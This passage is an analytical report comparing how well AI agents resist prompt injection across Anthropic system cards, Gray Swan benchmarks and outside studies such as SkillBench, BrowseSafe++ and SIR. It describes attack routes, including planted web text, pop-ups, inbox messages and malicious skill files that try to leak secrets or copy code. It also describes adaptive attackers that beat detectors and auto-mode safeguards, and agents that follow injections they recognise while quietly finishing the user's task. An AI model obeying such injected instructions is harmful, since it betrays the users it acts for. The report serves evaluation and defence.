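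Shade may also work better against older models. For the coding version of the test, Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the latest ones, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). Anthropic doesn't specify which models the computer-use attacker was trained against. If they were also older ones, part of each generation's improvement could come from the attacker having learned the weaknesses of earlier models.

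VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test was probably much the same as the later test of Opus 4.8, in which Shade also broke eight scenarios with safeguards on. If the tests were the same, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less often per attempt, but with safeguards the newer model was no safer against a persistent attacker.

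Mythos 5 may have resisted attacks slightly less well than the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's results on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8.

### Extended thinking

In July, extended thinking seemed to make no difference to Opus 5, whose rate was 0.54% with it and 0.39% without. Anthropic published corrected figures in September, and they look quite different. Gray Swan had discovered that the Claude 5 models were thinking in the runs labelled "without thinking", because a default setting had changed.

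| Model | No injection detectors: attempts / scenarios | With injection detectors: attempts / scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.07% / 2 of 14 | 0.07% / 2 of 14 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.18% / 1 of 14 | 0.18% / 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.57% / 4 of 14 | 3.29% / 5 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% / 4 of 14 | 1.46% / 4 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 4.86% / 7 of 14 | 1.04% / 4 of 14 |
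| Fable 5, thinking | 2.50% / 6 of 14 | 1.93% / 5 of 14 |

Without thinking, Opus 5 gave in to about 100 attempts instead of five. Sonnet 5's rate roughly doubled.

Thinking doesn't always help, however. In Anthropic's July figures for Opus 4.8, which the error didn't affect, thinking lowered the model's rate in coding from 17.4% to 7.0%. In the browser, the rate rose from 17.8% without thinking to 31.5% with it. On computer use the rates were close, at 6.2% and 7.1%. Anthropic doesn't explain why the browser rate was higher with thinking. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to notice an injection, but perhaps also more chances to find a reason for following a plausible one.

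The labelling mistake produced a near-repeat of the same test. Sonnet 5 could think in both of its July runs, yet its rates were 6.04% and 2.25%, and Shade broke seven scenarios in one run and four in the other. The thinking settings were not identical, so the difference may not be due to chance alone. It is still a good reason not to draw conclusions from a gap as small as the one between Sonnet 5 (2.25%) and Fable 5 (2.50%).

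More capable models weren't consistently better at resisting injected instructions in these results. Anthropic considered Fable 5 its most capable generally available model in July, but in the September table it was hijacked far more often than Opus 5 and about as often as Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 then did much better than Fable 5. It gave in to two attempts, compared with five for Opus 5, but its two were in different scenarios, while all five of Opus 5's were in the same one. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

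### Detectors on a screen and in code

Injection detectors reduced attack success less in computer use than in coding. In the July tests, with thinking on, they cut the attack success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 by 28% in computer use and 70% in coding. In coding, they also reduced the number of scenarios in which any attack succeeded from 23 to 15 out of 40. In computer use, that number rose from seven to eight, presumably by chance.

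One likely reason is that a computer-use agent often receives the injected text as part of an image. GPT-4.1 detected far fewer of RedTeamCUA's injections from screenshots than from text listings. Anthropic designed its detectors for its own products, so they should do better than GPT-4.1, but they may have similar difficulty with images.

For most of the models, detectors on computer use reduced the number of successful attempts but stopped all attacks in few additional scenarios, so they did little against an attacker who can try 200 variations.

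The exception in the September table is Sonnet 5 without thinking, whose rate fell by almost four fifths. The detectors made no measurable difference for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 with thinking, but hardly any attacks on these models succeeded even without detectors.

### A misuse filter that brings back an older model

Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has stricter filters against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. When one of these filters flags a request, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic began including these substitutions in its injection tests in September because its users encounter them too.

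A filter meant to prevent a different kind of harm sent some of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack. This had little effect on the computer-use result, where Opus 4.8 received about 10% of the requests and accounted for one of the two successful attacks. It largely determined the coding result, because injections in coding often look like hacking. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the coding requests that received a valid answer and carried out the injected instructions in 9.77% of them. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 and carried out none.

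Fable 5.1's clean record on those 369 requests is weaker evidence than it looks. The filter diverts requests that resemble cyberattacks, which may include the most dangerous injections, and nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have handled those.

### One model, three rates

The coding tests also show most clearly why rates from different system cards don't form a series. All figures below are shares of attempts on 40 scenarios, with thinking on and no injection detectors.

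| Model | July, original attacker | September, original attacker | September, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Fable 5 | – | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Fable 5.1 | – | 9.26% | 56.87% |

Opus 5's rate rose almost fivefold between the first two columns, although neither the model nor the attacker had changed. The main difference was that the September test included the misuse filters, which sent 57% of Opus 5's requests to Opus 4.8. None of Sonnet 5's requests went to another model, and its rate stayed the same.

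Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. Against Opus 5, it succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios and in 90.93% of attempts, up from 2.68% for the original version. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not an estimate of what users face, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios. The original version had also practised on them, so the increase comes from better training.

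The order of the models changed as well. Fable 5.1 was hijacked more than three times as often as Opus 5 by the original attacker, but considerably less often than Opus 5 by the stronger one. A ranking of models can therefore depend on how good the attacker is, even when every model faces the same one. In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came when an older model was answering in its place, whereas attacks on Opus 5 also succeeded when Opus 5 itself was answering.

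Model generations can be safely compared only when both models appear in the same table. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a coding environment in February. Five months later, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 was 7.03%. Anthropic's models may have become worse at resisting injections in code, but a better attacker or harder scenarios could also explain the difference.

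This also limits how much we can conclude from Fable 5.1's 0.07% result on computer use. Anthropic describes the stronger version of Shade only for coding. In coding tests, Opus 5 looked nearly immune until it faced a better-trained attacker, and nobody has published an equivalent test for computer use.

### Agents in a web browser

Anthropic tests browser use separately, with attacks by professional red-teamers instead of Shade. The agent runs in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, and encounters an injection in each of 129 web environments. The attacker gets ten attempts per environment. As in RedTeamCUA's main experiment, the agent always sees the attack.

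The safeguard in this test is auto mode, the automated review that Claude Code also uses. These are the July results with thinking on.

| Model | No safeguards: attempts / scenarios | Auto mode: attempts / scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% / 81 of 129 | 0.08% / 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% / 71 of 129 | 0% / 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% / 11 of 129 | 0% / 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% / 9 of 129 | 0% / 0 of 129 |

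The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the zero in the third row, which is the result for Opus 5 with auto mode. Without auto mode, at least one attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the environments. Auto mode also stopped nearly every attack on Opus 4.8, while almost a third of attempts succeeded without it, so the near-perfect results are mostly due to the safeguards.

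The results are still impressive, because even allowing for chance, no successes in 129 environments implies a true rate below about 3% for attacks and sites of this kind. It is less clear how far this extends to attackers who know about auto mode. Anthropic explained in September that the red-teamers had developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and that it then applied them to newer models, so the attacks were not adapted to those models. If Opus 4.7 was running without auto mode at the time, the red-teamers had no reason to design attacks that could get past auto mode. Anthropic also does not report alongside these results how many harmless actions auto mode blocked.

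Without safeguards, the models ranked differently in the browser than in computer use. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in the browser but worse in computer use. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded less than 1% of the time in computer use but nearly 30% of the time in the browser. A model's resistance in one setting evidently does not reliably predict its resistance in another, though the change from an automated attacker to human ones may explain some of the difference.

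The browser test also changed between July and September. In the earlier version, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, and at least once in 71 of 129 environments. In the later version, attacks on Fable 5, which is the same underlying model, succeeded in 6.04% of attempts, and at least once in 18 of 110 environments. Dropping 19 environments can't explain the difference by itself, since at least 52 of the 71 would have remained if the new set was part of the old one. Other settings must have mattered, but Anthropic doesn't discuss the difference.

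Attacks succeeded in 29 of the 1,100 browser attempts against Fable 5.1 in September, or 2.64%. In 21 of those 29 cases, an older model had taken over after a misuse filter triggered. Opus 4.8 handled 11% of the attempts and accounted for 20 of the successes. The attack success rate was therefore about 17% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for Fable 5.1 itself.

Anthropic's older browser figures use yet another unit. When it launched Opus 4.5 in its browser extension, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. It calculated the rate only over attacks that the model encountered.

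### Gray Swan's benchmark

Shade's results cover only Claude. To compare Claude models with other developers' models, Anthropic uses Gray Swan's benchmarks, which consist of attacks people have already written.

The earlier test, Agent Red Teaming, was difficult for models in 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, with rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. By mid-2026, Claude models resisted nearly all of the test's attacks, and Anthropic stopped reporting results because they no longer showed differences between models.

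Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, grew out of the public contest and its later rounds. The version in the July card has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The September version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | July version | September version |
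|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was the hardest of them to hijack, but it was barely harder to hijack than GPT-5.5. Opus 5 was hijacked well under half as often as Opus 4.8.

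A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate within 15 attempts would be about 38% (1 − 0.969^15), almost twice the actual 20.0%, so repeated attempts must often have failed on the same scenarios. For Opus 5, a single-attempt rate of 0.2% would give about 3% within 15 attempts, compared with an actual 2.0%. As a result, Sol's rate was about 15 times Opus 5's on a single attempt but ten times within 15.

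Opus 5's score more than doubled between the two versions. The added attacks are a likelier cause than the misuse filters, which were on in the September test, because requests that went to an older model succeeded about as often as the rest on this benchmark. Opus 5's margin over the best competing model also shrank, from eightfold over Meta's Muse Spark in July to less than twofold over Gemini 3.7 Flash in September. Anthropic describes all its models as substantially more robust than the others, which is generous to Fable 5, at 6.5% against 9.2%.

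Test conditions differed slightly between developers' models and, if anything, favoured Claude's competitors. Gray Swan tested Claude without its injection detectors but reached the other models through their public services, which may have included protections. It also found that models do worse on attacks that participants developed against them, so the September results leave out any model targeted in the contests.

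These scores cover more than computer use. Anthropic breaks Fable 5.1's 1.0% down into 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. If the overall score is an average over scenarios, computer use must make up only about a fifth of them, and the lower rates in the rest pull the average down. Another model with a higher overall score might have a lower rate on computer use.

### What other developers disclose

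OpenAI published injection rates for Operator and ChatGPT agent in 2025. More recent computer-use rates from OpenAI or Google are hard to find, including for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Anthropic's cards report results for other developers' models only on the mixed benchmark, so they don't supply these rates. The newest of those models are GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Because developers don't publish a figure for every model, buyers can't use their reports to compare how well Claude, GPT and Gemini agents resist injected instructions during computer use. A missing figure doesn't mean that a model is easy to hijack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

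Anthropic has released several models since Fable 5.1. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model matches or beats Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than previous models to follow at least some kinds of malicious instructions. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls the model more resistant to injection than Opus 5. These statements are too imprecise to add to the tables above, since "similar or better" could mean anything from no change to another tenfold drop.

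### Interested parties with better attackers

Anthropic sells the agents it tests, chooses the scenarios and decides which results to publish. It can also learn from each round before training the next model. It states that the browser environments never appear in training, but its account of the computer-use test includes no such statement about the 14 scenarios used there.

Anthropic's published results don't look like an attempt to flatter its products, however. The September correction raised Opus 5's rate with thinking turned off from 0.39% to 3.57%, and Anthropic has adopted the attacker that broke all 40 coding scenarios as its main coding test. Results from others also support its general claim that Claude models resist injections well. Claude models had some of the lowest rates in the public contest, and when the Qwen team ran RedTeamCUA's tests, Opus 4.8 did far better than the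 team's own model.

Developers can also test their models in ways that outsiders would struggle to match. They can switch safeguards off one at a time, pay professional red-teamers and give a trained attacker thousands of attempts. Opus 4.8 carried out RedTeamCUA's published injections in about 1% of tests or fewer, but Shade succeeded against it in half of the computer-use scenarios. A researcher who had only the published injections might have concluded that the model was close to immune.

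For that reason, a high rate reported by a developer deserves more trust than a low one. A company has little motive to invent successful attacks on its own model, so the seven scenarios in which attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded are good evidence of a weakness. The two successes in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 could reflect a very resistant model, an attacker that learned on older models, or an unrepresentative set of 14 scenarios, and outsiders can't tell which.

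Readers also can't judge how much harm the successful attacks would have done, because Anthropic doesn't describe the 14 scenarios or the injected actions in them. For the September browser test, Anthropic reports checking by hand that every successful attack was in a low-severity scenario, but it doesn't define low severity.

A live test would resolve some of these doubts, because attackers would target the newest model directly. Anthropic's earlier cards included results from a bug bounty of this kind. When it published the card for Opus 5, it was still setting up the bounty for that model.

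## Old attacks repeated on newer models, and attacks that adapt

Few researchers outside the companies have a trained attacker like Shade. Most test newer models with published injections or imitations of them. In 2026, these tests mostly produced success rates close to zero. When attackers could revise their text after each failure, they succeeded in 24% to 95% of tasks against models that had resisted nearly all the fixed attacks. The models most resistant to fixed attacks were not always the most resistant to revised ones.

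### Earlier techniques, rewritten by hand

Saban built CUA-HandCrafted, a browser test with eight mock sites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal. The agent sees a screenshot and a text description of the page, and has 10 to 15 steps to complete a task such as requesting leave. Saban wrote all the injections by hand, and ten of them imitate techniques from earlier papers, including WASP.

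Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both recent models at the time, carried out none of the injected actions in a combined 140 tests. With 95% confidence, the true pooled rate for these attacks is at most 2.6%.

The total is slightly too favourable because it includes four control runs that had no injection and leaves out a banking task. In that task, each model once obeyed a false notice that the work was already done. Saban excluded the task because its answer key held an outdated account balance, but the error affects only the score for the user's task, not whether the agent obeyed the notice. With the task included, attacks succeeded in 2 of 158 tests, which gives an upper limit of 4.5%.

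There is much less evidence on any single technique. Saban tried each of the ten imitations on two tasks, once per model, for 40 tests in all. GPT-5.4 always ran out of steps before finishing one of the two tasks, replying to an email. The agents finished the user's task in 28 of the 40 tests. No attack succeeded in those 28, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 12%.

Saban's injections were probably weak, so near-zero rates for newer models are poor evidence of progress. Saban tried 46 of the other injections on two older models in simple reading tasks. They succeeded only 6% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% on GPT-4o, nearly always with text saying that the task was complete. Yet GPT-4o finished 66% of the injected tasks in RedTeamCUA, which suggests that it is easy to mislead with stronger injections.

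Saban cites a browser test by Anthropic that is better evidence of progress. The attacker had several attempts at each scenario and succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6.

Saban also tested four versions of the standing instructions, including one that told the agent to follow any notice it saw on the page and another that told it to trust nothing there. Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Sonnet 4 carried out an injected action under any version. With the permissive version, Sonnet 4 once copied the layout that a fake notice demanded, but filled in placeholder letters instead of the user's real staff number.

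Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model, not its instructions. The models resisted even when told to obey the page, which is impressive, but Saban ran only six tests per version for each model, and none on GPT-5.4. Saban also accessed the models through their developers' services, which may run their own filters.

### Pop-ups and planted messages

Saban then repeated part of VPI-Bench, using its public mock sites and 25 tests per model. The models attempted to follow the injected instructions in one of 30 tests with pop-ups on the shopping, travel and news sites, and in five of 20 tests with text inside chat messages and emails.

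These actions were attempted but not completed. Most of the agents that followed a planted message went to Google Drive or Gmail, where a real login page stopped them. An attacker with a fake login page might have got further.

The drop for pop-ups is large. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began between 19% and 100% of the pop-up tasks, depending on the site and framework, while the later result of one in 30 has a 95% interval of 1% to 17%. Results for messages and emails may not have improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began about a third of those tasks in Browser Use, which is within the 11% to 47% interval for the later result of five in 20.

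Saban suggests that safety training has taught agents to resist pop-up attacks but not yet attacks in inbox text. The user's request could also explain the difference, since an agent asked to answer messages has more reason to act on what a message says.

Pop-ups may also be a bigger problem than one in 30 suggests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that adapted attacks compromised its browser agent and its computer-use agent an average of 92% of the time across about ten defences for each. Against one defence, SnapGuard, fixed attacks succeeded 16% of the time on the browser agent and 24% on the computer-use agent, while adapted ones succeeded 81% and 78% of the time. The frameworks and defences differ from Saban's, so these rates can't be applied to Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in Saban's browser.

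### An audit of six earlier studies

Saban also checked whether anyone could still reproduce the headline rates of six earlier studies: WASP, RedTeamCUA, the 2024 pop-up study, RL-Hammer, TRAP and MUZZLE. For each, Saban recorded whether the developer still offered the model behind the headline rate and whether the researchers had published their attack text. By Saban's count, four of the six used a retired model and unpublished attack text, so nobody can reproduce their rates.

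The audit's entries support a weaker claim. Of those four papers, only WASP had a headline model that was no longer available at all. TRAP and MUZZLE used several models, some of them still available, and Saban acknowledges elsewhere that RedTeamCUA's two headline models were available too. RedTeamCUA's attack text must also have been available, since Xiong and colleagues and the Qwen team both reused it.

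Saban planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic withdrew the model before the tests took place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun 58% of WASP's injected tasks, WASP's headline rate, while the newer models began none of Saban's imitations of those tasks. Without the old model, nobody can measure how much of that drop comes from better models and how much from weaker injected text or a different framework.

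Saban attributes most of the gap between the earlier rates (42% to 98%) and the new ones to attackers' use of reinforcement learning, which can produce odd-looking text that safety training doesn't cover. This explanation fits RL-Hammer, a trained attacker that succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, but not WASP, RedTeamCUA or the 2024 pop-ups, because people wrote those attacks.

For these three studies, differences in the models and the tasks are more likely explanations. Saban's users, unlike RedTeamCUA's, mostly wanted a form filled in or an item bought, so the agent had little reason to take advice.

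### The same models as coding agents

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did far worse in SkillBench, a companion test that Saban ran on coding agents. The attacker writes a skill file, which the agent loads before it starts work, to try to make the agent leak secrets or copy the user's code to an outside server. Saban wrote these attacks by hand too.

| Model | Best method | All methods tried |
|---|---|---|
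| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 of 100 (79%) | 227 of 340 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96 of 100 (96%) | 264 of 300 (88%) |

All 40 successful attacks on Sonnet 4.6 used the same method. The other two methods failed in all 80 tests, even though one of them had worked best on GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 seemed fully resistant to two attacks and had no resistance to the third, so neither the 100% success rate for that attack nor the 33% rate across all three describes the model well.

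Saban argues that safety training has focused on the browser, where most public tests take place, and has not carried over to coding. But the coding attacks also took a different route, through skill files instead of web pages. A skill file is meant to give the agent instructions, and the user chose to load it, whereas a web page is only supposed to supply information. Saban replies that in both cases a stranger's text misleads an agent working for an innocent user. That is true, but the agent still has a much better reason to obey the skill file.

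Other results suggest that how an attack reaches the agent matters more than the kind of work the agent is doing. In DTap, attacks through skills succeeded against GPT-5.4 far more often than attacks placed only in emails, files and other content. In Gray Swan's public contest, where attackers could plant text only in what the agent read, attacks succeeded least often in coding.

The effort put into the attacks may also have differed. The SkillBench release contains 54 numbered attack methods, which suggests a long search for ones that worked. The published comparison uses only three of them on Sonnet 4.6 and six on GPT-5.4. Scoring differed as well, with a language model judging the coding results and a program checking the browser results for telltale text, addresses and actions.

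The contrast is still a warning that a near-zero rate in a browser doesn't mean a model will resist injections elsewhere. Many computer-use agents can browse, run commands and load skills in a single session.

### A search that finds nothing

Saban also tried a small automated attacker on the browser test. The attacker made five attempts at each of ten combinations of task and injection, or 50 per model, and never succeeded.

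That result is very weak evidence of resistance. The attacker received only a success-or-failure signal for each attempt, so five failures gave it almost no information about what to change. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models against fixed injections, reports a similar outcome with a different automated attacker. In most set-ups that attacker had no successes to learn from, and *RAISED* explicitly does not count the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness. Saban likewise warns against citing CUA-HandCrafted as proof that agents are safe in deployment.

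### Seven models and up to 64 attempts

A much more persistent attacker did succeed. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that built DTap, tested seven models on the same 1,024 tasks. It started with injections, most of which a working browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. If the original injection failed, an automated attacker revised the text and tried again, for up to 64 attempts per task, including the first.

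The agents read each page as text and had tools for files, email and settings. They did not use a screen or mouse, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that do.

| Model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Attacker wants a changed answer | Attacker wants a changed file, message or setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
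| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The last two columns show the success rate within 64 attempts for two kinds of goal.

The first column alone is a poor guide for choosing a model. Kimi K2 followed the original injection on six of the 1,024 tasks and Sonnet 5 on 21, a difference too large to be chance. But once the attacker could revise the text, Kimi K2 followed the injection on 95% of tasks and Sonnet 5 on 31%. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between the first two columns is only 0.33, which is hard to distinguish from no correlation with so few models.

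The last column is the closest to what computer-use studies count as an injected action, because something in the user's account or files has to change. The percentages correspond to about 700 tasks in which the attacker wanted only a different answer and 291 in which the attacker wanted an action, so the overall rates mostly reflect the agents' answers rather than their actions.

The models also differ far more in the last column. Kimi K2's overall rate was about three times Sonnet 5's, but its rate on attacks that required an action was nearly twelve times as high. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 often wrote what the attacker wanted but seldom acted on it. The two Gemini models did both in more than 80% of tasks.

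More capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks much better than the smaller Haiku 4.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. The models also differ in age, so the effects of ability, release date and each developer's training can't be separated using the seven rates.

Some tasks were easy to attack. The attacker succeeded against all seven models on 284 tasks, and against Sonnet 5 on only about 30 others. If the models had failed independently of one another, the attacker would have succeeded against all seven on roughly 125 tasks. Because the attacker worked on each model separately, the overlap is evidence that the attacker's success depended heavily on how easy the scenario was to attack, as it may have in Gray Swan's contest.

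These rates are also per task, and each task could involve many attempts. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the attacker averaged 9.7 attempts per task, so about one attempt in ten succeeded.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

Models can still follow planted instructions that they are able to recognise, contrary to an assumption behind the prediction that better models will resist injections. Using the original injections, Chen and colleagues asked each of 15 models whether a page contained an injection, then separately had the same model carry out a user's task on that page. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, it had correctly flagged that page in the other test.

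Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages. Claude Opus 5.5 did both on 15.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 on 12.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2.9%, GPT-5.5 on 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%.

These rates are not directly comparable with Sonnet 5's 2.05% in the table above, because the two tests counted different things. This test counted a model as following an injection if it moved towards the instruction at all, for example by adopting a tone or format that only the injection had requested. The 2.05% counts only attacks that fully achieved their goal. The instructions in this test also told the agent to finish the job without asking for confirmation, which probably made every model more compliant.

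Even so, the Claude models partly followed many injections that they could identify when asked. They may have treated some of the requests as harmless, but a user would still want the agent to ignore them.

A separate detector has a similar weakness against revised text. Chen and colleagues trained one on their own data and placed it in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, where it blocked 94.5% of pages with the original injections.

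| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| User's task completed, no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

With the detector in place, the attacker needed more attempts but still succeeded on most tasks. The detector also blocked 7% of harmless pages, so the agent completed fewer of its users' ordinary tasks.

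### Revised attacks on a desktop agent

BrowseSafe++ does not show whether revising the attack text helps as much against agents that operate a real screen. Xiong and colleagues tested this with SIR, an automated attacker, on the same 50 RedTeamCUA forum tests they had used to try the original text.

| Model | RedTeamCUA's original text | New text, no learning from failures | New text, revised after failures |
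|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

The attacker had up to ten attempts per test in both of the last two columns, so the difference between them comes from learning, not extra tries. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the project page by Xiong and colleagues shows the rate rising from 8% to 14%, 20% and 28% over three rounds of revision. The original text alone had no successes against Gemini.

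With 50 tests per model, these rates are imprecise. The 95% interval is 17% to 42% for Gemini and 14% to 37% for Opus 4.8, so those two models can't be ranked with either kind of attack. Opus 4.6 was the easiest to hijack in every column, so the fixed attacks did identify the weakest model here, but they greatly understated the risk for all three.

Users would rarely have noticed the injected action, because the agent usually finished their task as well. Gemini carried out the injected action in 16 tests and finished the user's task in 14 of them. Only those 14 count towards its 28%. Stealing a file remained difficult, as in the original RedTeamCUA experiment. The attacker succeeded in one of ten tests against Gemini, one against Opus 4.8 and two against Opus 4.6.

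An attacker may not get ten attempts at the same user's task, but could practise on other tasks first. Xiong and colleagues tested this by letting SIR use what it had already learned in a single attempt at each of 50 new tests, built around a user task it had not attempted before.

| Model | One attempt, nothing learned beforehand | One attempt, after practice on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 48% |
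| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6% | 26% |

This is closer to what a real attacker could do, since anyone can buy access to the same models and practise in private. The new tests still used the same forum and a similar request, so it's unclear how well the lessons would apply to email or shopping.

The rate also depends on which adaptive attacker researchers choose. Xiong and colleagues ran two other methods on the same 50 tests, and these succeeded against Gemini 6% and 14% of the time, compared with 28% for SIR. They had to adapt one of the two to a desktop it wasn't designed for, which may have weakened it. But a study that used only that method would have reported Gemini as almost immune, even with an adaptive attacker.

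*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a similar result: attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The team's automated attacker still succeeded against every model tested, and it did better when a more capable model powered it. The tests used agents that call tools, not agents that use a screen. The injected actions were harmless and unrelated to the user's request, so a model that avoids only dangerous-looking actions would not be expected to refuse them.
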